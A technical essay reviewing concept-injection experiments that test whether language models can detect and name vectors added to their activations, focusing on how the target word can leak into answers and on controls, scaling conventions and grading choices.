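The vectors made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Measured against the model's usual preference for "NO", this increase looked like 97.3% detection accuracy. But the gap between "yes" and "NO" started at −3.96, so even a shift of 3.19 would leave the average answer at "NO".

Not every model fails the way Llama did. Lindsey found no general increase in "yes" answers in Opus 4.1. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues removed the injection's effect on the 200 features that most directly promote "Yes", and detection barely changed. Llama itself did better when Hahami and colleagues asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, a question that a general "yes" can't answer. It was right up to 88% of the time. Detection is therefore less vulnerable than naming to the target word passing from the vector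 into the answer, but only a comparison with unrelated questions can show that a "yes" is about the injection.

### Why leakage matters less for a verbalizer

Saying that a model introspected is a claim about how it arrived at its answer. Lindsey requires the report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state, and to come from inside the model instead of from its earlier output. A leaked word can meet all three conditions. If the experimenter injects "bread" and the word leaks, the answer "bread" is correct, it would change if the experimenter injected "justice" instead, and the model may not have written anything relevant beforehand. Leakage fails Lindsey's fourth condition, that the model must represent the fact that it has a thought about bread before it reports one. When the word could have leaked, a correct answer adds very little evidence that the model met this condition.

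People who test a verbalizer usually want to know only whether it can turn a vector into an accurate description. If the vector contains the word "bread" and the verbalizer outputs "bread", it has read the vector correctly. Reading off the word is legitimate here because the verbalizer doesn't need to recognize a state of its own.

Leakage still limits what such a check can show. In the example with v = (2, 1, 0), a verbalizer could answer "bread" from the first coordinate without being able to read the second. The logit lens might then do just as well, with no training. Such a verbalizer would fail on (0, 1, 0), which has the same meaning but almost none of the word. This is a serious weakness for use on activations that represent a plan or a situation with no single name.

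## Vectors and controls that keep the target word out

An experimenter would ideally inject the vector (0, 1, 0), which holds the meaning of "bread" but almost none of the word. The coordinates of a real residual stream aren't labelled "word" or "meaning", so experimenters can only approximate this vector. They can build it from material that doesn't contain the word, or subtract the part that promotes the word. They can also stop the injection before the answer begins, or compare the result with injections that could not have leaked the word.

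### Texts that evoke the concept without naming it

A passage about kneading, ovens and crusts brings bread to mind without using the word. If the positive texts never contain "bread" or "breaded", the activations have no such token to store, which mostly prevents the model from naming the concept by reading a stored spelling. Injection tests have used such texts for only a few concepts. Lindsey's hand-made "all caps" pair evokes its concept without naming it, as do some of the "betrayal" sentences from Hahami and colleagues, such as the one about a friend who revealed a secret.

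Leaving the word out of the texts doesn't stop the model from predicting it. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) built an "analogy vector" by taking activations at the last token of prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and subtracting those from prompts such as "Explain [concept] technically". The analogy prompts that Xu quotes don't contain "imagine", yet "Imagine" had the largest share in the vector of the six words Xu checked. Its unembedding direction accounted for about 10% of the vector's length in Gemma 2, compared with under 4% for "analogy", which the prompts do contain. Models often open an analogy with "Imagine", so the vector probably includes the model's prediction of the first word of its reply.

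A bread vector built from texts that never use the word "bread" could still carry the word, especially if the experimenter records activations where the model is about to name the topic. Recording in the middle of the passage should make this less likely. The experimenter can also apply the logit lens to the finished vector to see how high "bread" ranks among the output tokens.

Leaving the target word out of the passages narrows the vector's meaning. Passages about kneading and ovens produce a vector that represents baking as much as bread, and they leave out sandwiches, bakeries and breadwinners. A model that answers "baking" may have described the vector correctly.

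### Averages over translations and synonyms

The words "bread", "Brot" and "pan" have the same meaning but different spellings. If a model represents that meaning the same way in each language, averaging their vectors across languages should preserve the meaning and dilute whatever is specific to each spelling.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the first half of this idea in Llama 2 7B. They wrote prompts asking for translations of a word such as "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, recorded the residual stream at the word's last token in each, and averaged the five results. They then ran a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different word, such as "lemon", and replaced the activations at that word with the average at a chosen layer and all later ones.

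The model wrote the Chinese word for "book" with high probability when the replacement started anywhere in its first half. The average across languages worked better than a recording from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so it came from mixing languages and not just from having more recordings. Five other models also did better with the average.

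If the recording in language i is roughly a concept part z_c plus a language part z_i, the average over k languages is

(1/k) Σ h_{c,i} ≈ z_c + (1/k) Σ z_i

Averaging a model's activations for the same word in k languages keeps the concept part at full size. To turn this average into a concept vector, an experimenter would subtract the average for other words in the same languages, which also removes the language parts. The part that represents each word's spelling remains, but at 1/k of its original size, or a fifth with five languages.

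Dumas and colleagues also inserted averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones it gave when prompted with the word itself, or closer. The averaged activations therefore contain enough meaning for the model to describe the concept, which a vector that only raised the logit of one word would not.

Leaving English out of the average doesn't guarantee that the vector excludes the English word. Earlier research that Dumas and colleagues build on found that the logit lens often shows the English word in the middle layers before the word in the target language, whatever languages the prompt uses. An average of German, Chinese and Russian recordings might therefore still directly raise the probability of "bread".

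Averaging also removes meaning that the languages don't share. English "bank" can also mean a riverbank, but the usual translations of its financial sense don't have that meaning. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, and they note that they didn't study words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready translation to average with. The definition experiment used words for things that can be pictured.

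An experimenter could apply the same method within one language by averaging over synonyms. A "secrecy" vector, for example, could be built from "concealment", "hiddenness" and "privacy", leaving out "secrecy". The average would lose whatever distinguishes secrecy from privacy, so any of the four words would be a reasonable answer. Averaging over synonyms or translations is still a proposal for injection tests. Dumas and colleagues replaced activations instead of adding a vector to them, and they didn't ask the model to report on its own state.

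### Subtracting the word's own direction

The direct push can be removed by calculation. Let u be the unembedding row for "bread", scaled to length one. Then

v′ = v − (v · u)u

has a dot product of zero with u, so it no longer raises the logit of "bread" through the unembedding. This operation is called *projecting out* u.

In the earlier example, the concept vector v was (2, 1, 0) and the unembedding row for "bread" was (0.8, 0.1, 0). Scaling the row to length one gives u ≈ (0.992, 0.124, 0), so v · u ≈ 2.11. Subtracting (v · u)u from v leaves v′ ≈ (−0.09, 0.74, 0). The word coordinate is now close to zero, but the meaning coordinate has also fallen, from 1 to 0.74, because the unembedding row overlaps with the meaning of bread. The more they overlap, the more meaning the subtraction removes.

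Many models multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before the unembedding, so u has to include those factors. Each spelling of the word also has its own unembedding row. Xu's formula for several words subtracts one projection per row, which is exact only if the rows are at right angles to each other. Suppose the rows for two spellings each have a dot product of 1 with v and 0.5 with each other. Subtracting both projections leaves v with a dot product of 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 with each row, so the "cleaned" vector directly lowers the logits of both spellings. The experimenter can avoid this by first replacing the rows with directions that span the same space and are at right angles to each other.

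Xu used projection because the analogy vector stopped working properly at high strengths. At strength 2, the original vector made Gemma write "imagine" 37 to 40 times in a reply, up from at most twice without steering. After projection, Gemma wrote it 3 to 6 times. In Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 4 to 1. Even after projection, the vector made models explain things by analogy. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the average score for answers to plainly worded questions from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while explicitly asking for an analogy gave 4.54.

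The subtraction shortened the vector by only 1–5%, which Xu takes to mean that the vector's content is mostly semantic. The small change in length is weak evidence for this, because *Verbalizable Representations* found that a small part of each vector was sufficient for naming.

At strengths of 3 and above, the vector with "imagine" projected out could make the model repeat "Okay" or "picture". "Picture" can also open an analogy, so the projection may have blocked one word without removing the tendency to start an analogy. Similarly, a bread vector with "bread" projected out might produce "loaf" because it represents bread, or because it still raises the logit of "loaf". If the projection is done at a middle layer, later layers can also use what remains of the vector to raise the logit of "bread".

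Xu measured steering and didn't ask a model to identify anything. *Verbalizable Representations* has the closest equivalent in an injection test. It removed 16 token directions from the concept vector, and the remainder rarely led the model to name the concept. That result is consistent with leakage. But the 16 directions for "bread" may well include words such as "flour" and "loaf", in which case removing them would also remove much of the meaning.

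### Injecting only during an earlier turn

An experimenter can also leave the vector as it is and keep it away from the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do this by using the way a transformer remembers a conversation. At every layer, the model stores two vectors for each token, called a key and a value, and attention at later tokens reads from this store, the *KV cache*. A trial has four steps:

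1. The experimenter fixes the text of the first user message and the model's reply to it.
2. The model processes this text with the concept vector added in layers 21 to 42, so the cache reflects the injection.
3. The experimenter removes the vector, and the model processes a second message asking whether it detects an injected thought.
4. The experimenter supplies the words "The answer is" and reads the probability of "yes" as the next token.

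The text is identical in injected and control trials, and the model writes nothing while the vector is active, so it can't infer the injection from its own strange output. The vector also never acts on the position where the model chooses its answer, so it can't directly influence that choice. But attention can carry forward the traces the vector left in the cache, including any trace of the word's spelling or of a plan to say it.

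The document about access to earlier states raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. It also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, so it supplied both a mechanism and evidence that the answer could be yes. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* that meaningless filler of the same length gave a probability of 4.8% after an injection, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the rise.

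The document doesn't help every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered the average accuracy on injected and control trials from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model claimed an injection on 97% of controls. In Qwen, a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well without any explanation. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that the concept alone might produce a "yes" to that question, even if the model doesn't recognize an injection.

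The noise control replaced each concept vector with a random one of the same length in each layer. Over 16 combinations of question and document, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. One combination was an exception, where random vectors raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. An arbitrary disturbance of the same size therefore can't explain most of the effect.

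### Answering with a number

vgel and colleagues couldn't get Qwen to name injected concepts freely, and they noticed that it tended to guess generic words. They therefore gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, in a new order each time, and asked for the number. A vector that raises the logit of "bread" doesn't raise the logit of "2", so simply promoting the target word can't produce the right answer.

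Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the result as *mutual information*, which is how much an answer reveals about which concept was injected. It would be 0 bits if the answers were unrelated to the injections, and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if every answer were right. They found 0.61 bits without the explanatory document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 prompt combinations reached 1.66 bits.

The average hides large differences between concepts. The table covers the prompt with the explanatory document. The last column follows from the published averages.

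| Concept | Probability of its number when injected | Average probability of its number when another concept was injected |
|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7% | 36% |
| truth | 95.6% | 24% |
| love | 38.9% | 0.6% |
| fear | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| death | 5.9% | 11% |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" has the highest score, but Qwen also favored it when the experimenters had injected a different concept. The answer "love" is much better evidence, because it was about 68 times as probable after an injection of love as after injections of other concepts. Injecting bread did not change the probability of the answer "bread".

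These probabilities come from the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, where the information was near its peak, but it was lower in the model's final output. The researchers chose the nine concepts partly because they had worked well for detection.

Having the model answer with a number doesn't rule out every use of spelling, because the list still contains the word "love". The model could match a stored trace of that token against the list and return the number beside it. Listing descriptions, such as "deep affection for someone", instead of the words could make this harder. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected representation may simply persist until later layers read it, and they don't claim that the model represents the fact that it has a thought.

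The post *Introspection or entropy?* describes another test in which producing the word doesn't help the model. The question names a concept, as in "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", and the experimenter injects either "oceans" or a distant concept such as "masquerades". A model that can identify the injected concept should be more likely to say yes when it matches the one in the question. Across 50 concepts, none of 14 open-weight models showed a significant difference. The comparison pools seven layers and five injection strengths, which could hide an effect that exists in only a few layers. Still, the result suggests that a "yes" from these models carries little information about which concept was injected.

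### Unrelated yes-or-no questions

Asking an unrelated question during an injection checks whether the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. It did in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Opus 4.1. Hahami and colleagues subtracted Llama's shift towards "yes" on factual questions from its shift on the detection question. The average difference was −0.01 logits, so nothing in those answers was specific to the injection.

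The studies of the two models measured different things, though. Lindsey counted answers, and Hahami and colleagues compared logits. *Introspection or entropy?* points out that a large logit shift may leave the answers unchanged if "yes" starts out very improbable. Suppose an injection moves the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits up by 3 on every question:

| Gap before injection | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after |
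|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| −2 | 12% | 73% |

If the first row is the factual question and the second is the detection question, only detection seems to respond. Opus 4.1's unchanged answers are therefore weaker evidence than unchanged logits would be.

The same problem affects some of the controls in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Answer probabilities moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, they moved more on these questions than on the detection question, though with the explanatory document the detection question moved further, by 39.1 points. Their noise control avoids the problem because it uses the same question, with the same starting probability, for both kinds of vector.

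*Introspection or entropy?* found that, averaged across its 14 models, injections moved detection questions towards "yes" about as much as factual ones, with a difference of 0.013 logits. In individual models, the difference ranged from +4.14 to −2.83. The post attributes most of the shifts to a loss of confidence, meaning that injections shrink the gap between "yes" and "no" whichever answer is ahead. If an injection halves every gap, a question that starts at −4 moves up by 2, and one that starts at +4 moves down by 2.

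To test this, the experimenter reversed the questions, asking whether the Earth is round and whether the trial was a control. A general push towards "yes" should strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, while a loss of confidence should weaken it. The averages for individual models were mixed, but comparing questions by their starting gap showed that large gaps shrank in both directions. A factual question is therefore a fair control only if its starting gap is close to that of the detection question.

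Even a well-matched factual question can't rule out the possibility that a model says yes to the question about injection because that answer lets it mention the concept. Agreeing that the Earth is flat doesn't give it that opportunity. Ruling this out requires a prompt like Lindsey's, which lets the model talk about the concept whichever answer it gives. Yes-or-no questions also can't show how a model found the name of the concept.

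### Random and reversed vectors

A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is almost at right angles to any given unembedding row. It also contains neither the target word's spelling nor a plan to say it, so it rules out all three ways a vector could supply the word.

Lindsey found that random vectors made Opus 4.1 report an injection only when they matched the length of a concept vector injected at strength 8. Even then, it reported an injection in just 9 of 100 trials, compared with a success rate of about 20% for concept vectors at strength 2. The real gap is probably wider, because a concept-vector trial counted as a success only if Opus 4.1 also named the concept, a requirement that can't apply to random vectors. Its reports evidently depend on more than the size of the disturbance.

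A random vector lacks both the concept's meaning and its word, so if a model detects "bread" but misses a random vector, either could explain the difference. To separate them, the experimenter needs a vector that keeps the meaning without the word, which averaging and projection are meant to produce.

Reversed vectors match ordinary ones more closely. The vector −v has the same length as v and lies along the same line, but it lowers the target word's logit by as much as v raises it. Reversed vectors triggered reports about as well as ordinary ones, so raising the target word's logit can't be necessary for detection. But a reversed vector raises the logits of other words, and one of those words could leak into the output, although Lindsey suspects that Opus 4.1 made up the words it named.

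Random vectors do much better when the model has to say where an injection happened. In the nine-sentence test from Rubin and colleagues, guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. These results are for injections at layer 6 of OLMo 3 32B, with each vector four times as long as a typical activation there:

| | Concept vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 42.8% | 32.6% |
| Linear classifier trained on the activations | 86.1% | 80.2% |

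The model answers with a sentence number, which doesn't depend on the concept's name, so leakage can't explain a correct answer. The model also doesn't need to interpret the concept to answer correctly. Random vectors produced about two-thirds of the above-chance accuracy that concept vectors did.

The location of an injection may be available even without training. In networks with random weights, a classifier identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time with random vectors at twice that strength, compared with 11.5% when nothing was injected. After 256 more tokens of text, it was still right 21.5% of the time. The architecture itself carries forward a trace of the injection's position, and a trained model may only have to learn to use this trace.

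Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. It answered correctly up to 83% of the time for injections in early layers, but only at chance (50%) for injections in layers 15 to 30. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain the above-chance results here either. The model has to make some comparison of injection strength, but again it doesn't have to identify the concept.

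### Injected concepts compared with words in the prompt

In Lindsey's test, every trial has either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model that only noticed something odd would score as well as one that recognized an injection. Singh and colleagues added a *gaslight* condition, in which they push the model towards a concept through the prompt, without injecting anything into its activations. The prompts include lines such as "You are obsessed with bread" and orders to mention bread in every response.

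When the only options were an injected thought or no injected thought, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of gaslight trials and none of the control trials. In gaslight trials, text inclines the model to talk about the concept without any injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also often classified these trials as injections. Gemma's result fits the objection that an inclination to talk about a concept can produce a "yes". But "injected thought" is not an absurd description of the text's effect, and the model had no better option.

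In another version, the model could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With a prompt laid out as a conversation, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because, after an injection, the model chose each kind of interference about equally often. With their other prompt, the model was near chance. But in the table, Llama claimed an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after the gaslight text, so its answers contain some information about which had occurred, even though it often chose the wrong label.

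Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also object that text changes a model's internal state too, so a model might have access to that state and still misidentify what caused it. The comparison therefore tests whether a model can identify the source of a concept, which is harder than detecting the concept. A model that passed would not be reporting an injection whenever it had a strong tendency to talk about bread, but it could still have found the word "bread" by any of the three routes.

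## Why some concepts are easier to name than others

Results can differ greatly from word to word even when every vector is built with the same recipe and injected at the same layer and strength. The most detailed figures come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, whose 500 word-prompt vectors cover Lindsey's 50 words and 450 others. Macar and colleagues injected each vector into Gemma 3 27B 100 times, at layer 37 and strength 4.

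Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the words, with a mean of 38.2% and a median of 30.0%. Gemma detected 55 of the words at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. The words' ranking by detection rate stayed much the same when the trial number in the prompt changed (the average rank correlation was 0.88), so the variation is not sampling noise.

Naming rates varied less than detection rates. When Gemma claimed a detection, it named the right concept 46.9% of the time for words it rarely detected and 66.1% of the time for words it detected in at least 90% of trials. At these rates, Gemma would both detect and name a word with a 95% detection rate in about 0.95 × 0.661 = 63% of trials, and a word with a 10% detection rate in about 0.10 × 0.469 = 5%. Nearly all of that gap comes from detection. The 63 words that Gemma never detected have no such naming rate, so only forced identification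 can show whether Gemma could name them.

"Garlic" had a detection rate of 100%. In one reply, Gemma described the thought as pungent and wrote that it could practically smell it. "Irony" had a rate of 0%, but one reply that denied an injected thought compared the situation to being a character in a philosophical joke. The vector therefore seems to have influenced the text without leading to a report. "Silk" also had a rate of 0%, and its vector had no visible effect on the text. Macar and colleagues describe the easily detected words as concrete, rich in sensory detail and distinctive. But "pillows", "silk" and "mirrors" are concrete too, and Gemma never detected them. Macar and colleagues call these words semantically generic, which is reasonable, but they did not measure this.

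Models also name some words more often than others. *Did I See It or Think It?* injected concepts for 150 picturable objects into Gemma and sampled five answers for each. Gemma detected the injection and named the object in 32.1% of the answers. If every object had been equally likely to be named, Gemma would have named about 128 of them at least once, but it named 70.

Concepts differ just as much in how easily the model identifies them when it only has to pick a number from a list. The prompt that worked best for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined a poetically worded question with a text about the history of introspection in psychology. With it, Qwen's late layers gave the right number a probability of 99.9% for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but they never identified "cats" or "bread".

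### What separates detected vectors from missed ones

Macar and colleagues divided the words at a detection rate of 32%, which put 242 in a detected group and 258 in a missed group. They chose this cut because it made the groups easiest to tell apart from the vectors alone, so later measures of how separable the groups are may be slightly flattering. They then took the difference between the two group averages:

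d = μ_detected − μ_missed

A vector's position along d is its dot product with d, after scaling d to length one. This position predicted detection better than the simpler properties they tried:

| Property of the vector | Rank correlation with detection |
|---|---|
| Position along d | 0.607 |
| Verbalizability (the score it gives its own name) | 0.367 |
| Highest score it gives any token | 0.087 |
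| Length | −0.151 |

Longer vectors did slightly worse because they tended to lie towards the end of d associated with missed vectors. Among vectors at similar positions along d, longer ones did slightly better (0.161). Verbalizability doesn't seem to drive detection either, since rotating missed vectors towards the nearest unembedding rows did not make Gemma detect them more often. Verbalizability could still help with naming, where word leakage should matter most.

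The direction d seems to run from uncertainty at the missed end to fact at the detected end. The logit lens gives high scores to "confused" and "ambiguous" at the missed end and to "facts" and "knowledge" at the detected end. Prompts about concrete objects, code and science produce activations towards the detected end, while prompts about abstract concepts or the model's own identity produce activations towards the missed end. Adding d during ordinary prompts made Gemma's replies more enthusiastic and assertive.

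Macar and colleagues suggest that concepts at the factual end stand out more when they appear out of context. Alternatively, these vectors may make Gemma more willing to say that it has detected something. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, concept injections never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes". Injections could still make a model more willing to make claims about its own state.

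Detection also has something like a threshold along d. When the experimenters injected blends of the two group averages, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% slightly beyond the detected average. Near the steep part of the curve, a small difference in position changes the detection rate a lot, which may help explain why so many words score either near 0% or above 90%.

If position along d were all that mattered, exchanging it between the groups would exchange their detection rates. Macar and colleagues tested this by splitting each vector into two parts,

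v = (v · d̂)d̂ + r

where d̂ is d scaled to length one and r is everything at right angles to it. They then replaced one part with the same part of a random vector from the other group.

| Vector injected | Detected group | Missed group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Position along d from the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder r from the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Each exchange moved the rates about halfway, so the position and the remainder both affect detection. The researchers repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection in a regression. Exchanging the remainder then had the larger effect, lowering the detected group's rate from 65.3% to 31.6%, while exchanging the position lowered it to 49.6%. No single direction is enough to explain which words Gemma detects. These tests also can't measure naming, because a vector with the position of "garlic"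 and the remainder of "irony" has no correct name.

### Concrete words in Gemma, abstract words in Opus

Lindsey found a different pattern in Opus 4.1. The model was tested on five categories of 50 words each and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 nouns in two larger open-weight models and also found many abstract words among the easiest to detect. The two models' top-ten lists have no words in common. Qwen3-235B's list includes "effect", "statement" and "situation", and Llama 3.1 405B's includes "privilege", "balance" and "coincidence".

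The Gemma and Opus results could differ partly because they were measured differently. The Gemma rates count detection alone, while Lindsey's also require the right name. The naming requirement could favor abstract nouns if graders are more generous to them, since "honor" is closer to "dignity" than "cotton" is to "silk". But Lederman and Mahowald ranked their words by detection, so the naming requirement can't explain why abstract words did well in their study.

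The baseline set is another possible explanation, since subtracting mostly concrete words can give abstract words longer vectors and therefore stronger injections. This fits the Gemma data, where vectors towards the concrete end of d tended to be shorter (the correlation between length and position was −0.370). In Opus, which Lindsey tested at the fairly low strength of 2, the extra length might have pushed abstract nouns over a threshold. In Gemma, the extra length did not make up for their position on d. Repeating the Opus comparison with all vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the advantage for abstract nouns remains.

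The baseline could also affect detection by changing the direction of the concept vectors. Changing the baseline adds the same vector to every concept vector, so a more abstract baseline would move them all towards the concrete end, where detection is high in Gemma. If detection has a threshold, this could raise the detection rates of many words at once without changing the difference between any two vectors. This is a prediction from the algebra, not an experimental result.

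Which concepts are easy to name probably also depends on the model. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma most responsible for refusing requests, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Many missed vectors must therefore have effects that Gemma could report but is discouraged from reporting by its training. Other companies train their models differently, so their models may detect different words. A word that one model never detects in tests may still be detectable, by that model or by another.

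### What a strength of 2 means

A fair comparison between concepts also depends on the size of the injections, and experimenters scale them with α in three ways. Suppose two concept vectors have lengths (norms) of 2 and 6, a typical activation in that layer has length 10, and α = 2.

| Convention | Vector added | Size for the first concept | Size for the second concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | αv | 4 | 12 |
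| Unit vector | αv̂ | 2 | 2 |
| Scaled to a typical activation of length r | αrv̂ | 20 | 20 |

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one. With raw vectors, the second concept's injection is three times as long as the first's. The other two conventions give both concepts injections of equal length, but the same α produces a small injection under one and an injection twice as long as the activation under the other.

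Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Lederman and Mahowald all inject raw vectors. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues multiply principal components of length one by a strength of 20 and inject them in 22 layers at once. Other papers scale the injection to the length of the model's activations, but they measure that length differently. *Did I See It or Think It?* uses the activation length at each token where it injects, while Rubin and colleagues use the median over the tokens of nine sentences. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) multiplies unit vectors by 84.5, the median activation length at layer 42 of its model, and then by the strength.

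The lengths of Macar and colleagues' vectors vary considerably, with an average of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982. At strength 4, a word whose vector is one standard deviation longer than average gets an injection of about 22,600, and a word whose vector is one standard deviation shorter gets about 14,700. *Did I See It or Think It?* used the same model and layer with α = 0.2. This setting is on a different scale from strength 4, so it doesn't mean the injection was 20 times weaker. It would match an average injection at strength 4 if Gemma's activations at that layer had a length of about 93,000.

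Researchers scale concept vectors to the size of activations mainly to compare layers. Raw concept vectors in Gemma grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so a fixed α gives much larger injections in later layers. But injections of the same relative size can still have different effects in different layers and models. When Rubin and colleagues injected vectors four times as long as a typical activation into OLMo 3 32B, the model located the altered sentence 89.6% of the time for injections at layer 0 but only 37.7% for injections at layer 6. Across the six models in *Did I See It or Think It?*, the relative strength that worked best ranged from 0.2 to 1.3.

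No convention for setting vector length is neutral between concepts. A raw vector's length reflects how far the word's activation lies from the baseline average. Lengths may differ because the concepts really differ or because of the chosen baseline. Scaling all vectors to the same length removes these differences, but it also amplifies any random variation in the short ones.

### Between no effect and incoherent text

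Whatever the convention, only a limited range of strengths is useful. The model doesn't detect injections below that range and can't give a coherent answer above it. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma usually failed to detect injections at α = 0.1, did best at 0.2, and could fail to follow the answer format at 0.4 or more. Stronger injections also made it more likely to report the concept as visible in a blank gray image, which it did in 22.7% of trials at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. Lindsey saw a similar effect in Opus 4.1, where an overly strong "dust" vector led the model to report a faint speck of dust.

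For Llama 3.1 405B, the range of usable strengths was narrow. Lederman and Mahowald used strengths 7 to 10 because detection at strengths 3 to 6 stayed below 25% even in the best layer. At 11, the model's replies became almost entirely incoherent in late layers.

The best strength also differs between concepts. Lindsey found that the model failed to detect some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others. A ranking at one fixed strength therefore partly reflects which concepts have a useful range that includes that strength. "Pillows", for example, might do better at 2 or 6 than at 4. To account for this, an experimenter can test each concept at several strengths, choose its best strength on one set of trials and score it at that strength on another set, since using the same trials for both would inflate the result.

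Near the top of the range, the detection rate depends on how incoherent replies are counted. Macar and colleagues count them as failures to detect, while Lederman and Mahowald leave them out. If only 20 of 100 replies are coherent and the model claims a detection in 10 of those, the rate is 10% by the first method and 50% by the second.

### When the model guesses "apple"

A model that detects an injection often names it with a *default guess*, a word it tends to give whatever concept the experimenter injected. Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 replies in which Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept. In 3,542 of them (74.8%), it answered "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high among both models' wrong answers.

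Other models do this too. Macar and colleagues noticed that numbering the trial 30 reliably made Gemma report "apples". *Did I See It or Think It?* added a direction that made Gemma more likely to claim an injection, and Gemma then gave answers such as "apple" and "happiness" when no concept had been injected. In its false reports, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests named "apple" and "elephant" most often.

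It isn't clear why the models prefer "apple". When asked to name a word, Qwen answers "apple" with a probability of 97%. Llama does so with a probability of only 0.01%, yet it still guesses "apple" after injections. Even with "apple" left out, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected words.

Default guesses lower the naming score of most concepts, because the model may answer "apple" before the vector leads it to the right word. In Qwen, wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. A test that allows only a one-word answer could therefore give lower naming scores than one that allows a paragraph, even with the same vectors.

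Correct naming also depended more than detection did on the injection continuing. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped it at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections in layers 50 to 90. They also tested putting the concept's word into the conversation. For an injected "bread", for example, they changed the model's first reply from "Ok." to "Bread." Across all the concepts, this raised correct naming at layer 35 from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points in any layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an injection without access to its content, and that the right name comes from the vector's ordinary effect on what the model says.

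For a few concepts, default guesses raise the score instead. A model that answers "apple" to everything would get full marks whenever the experimenter injected "apple". *Did I See It or Think It?* scores the answers against randomly chosen labels, which can't reveal this problem. If a model said "apple" in 10% of all trials and "apple" was one of 150 concepts, random labels would match that answer in fewer than 0.1% of trials, but the model would name "apple" correctly in 10% of the trials that injected it, even if the injection had no effect. A better correction is to take the score for each concept and subtract how often the model gives that name when the experimenter has injected something else.

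### Long names and near misses

Some concepts have names that the model can't write in one token. Macar and colleagues' 500 words include 81 of these, which have no verbalizability score, so the correlation between verbalizability and detection is based on the other 419. Names of several tokens are also a problem for measures that use only the next token. If the first token of "xylophones" is "x", a high probability for "x" doesn't show that the model is about to write "xylophones".

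When a concept's name is split into several tokens, the experimenter can multiply the tokens' probabilities to get the probability of the whole name. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95, each given the tokens before it, the name has a probability of about 0.26. Most of the uncertainty is in the first token, because few words start with it and the rest is easy to predict. Leaving out multi-token names is simpler, but it biases the sample towards common words, which models also tend to give as default guesses.

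A grader also needs a rule for answers that are close but not exact. The graders used by Lindsey and by Macar and colleagues accept a closely related concept. Lederman and Mahowald told theirs to be very lenient and accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "weather" for "lightning". Their 821 concepts did not include "apple" but did include "fruit", "banana" and "lemon", so this grader could count the default guess "apple" as correct for those words. For the test in which they stopped the injection early, they searched the replies for the word itself because the grader was sometimes too permissive.

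The lenient grader counted related guesses as correct, so the guesses marked wrong were bound to be mostly unrelated to the injected concepts. This also weakens the paper's use of that lack of connection as evidence that detection is independent of content. The large number of "apple" answers is still hard to explain, though, if the model can read the vector's content.

*Did I See It or Think It?* compares graders by measuring how well each agrees with a person's labels for 307 pairs of concepts and answers. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Requiring the exact word scored 0.92, and two language models used as judges scored 0.93 and 0.95. Accepting an answer if its text embedding was closer to the target than to any of the other 149 concepts scored 0.65.

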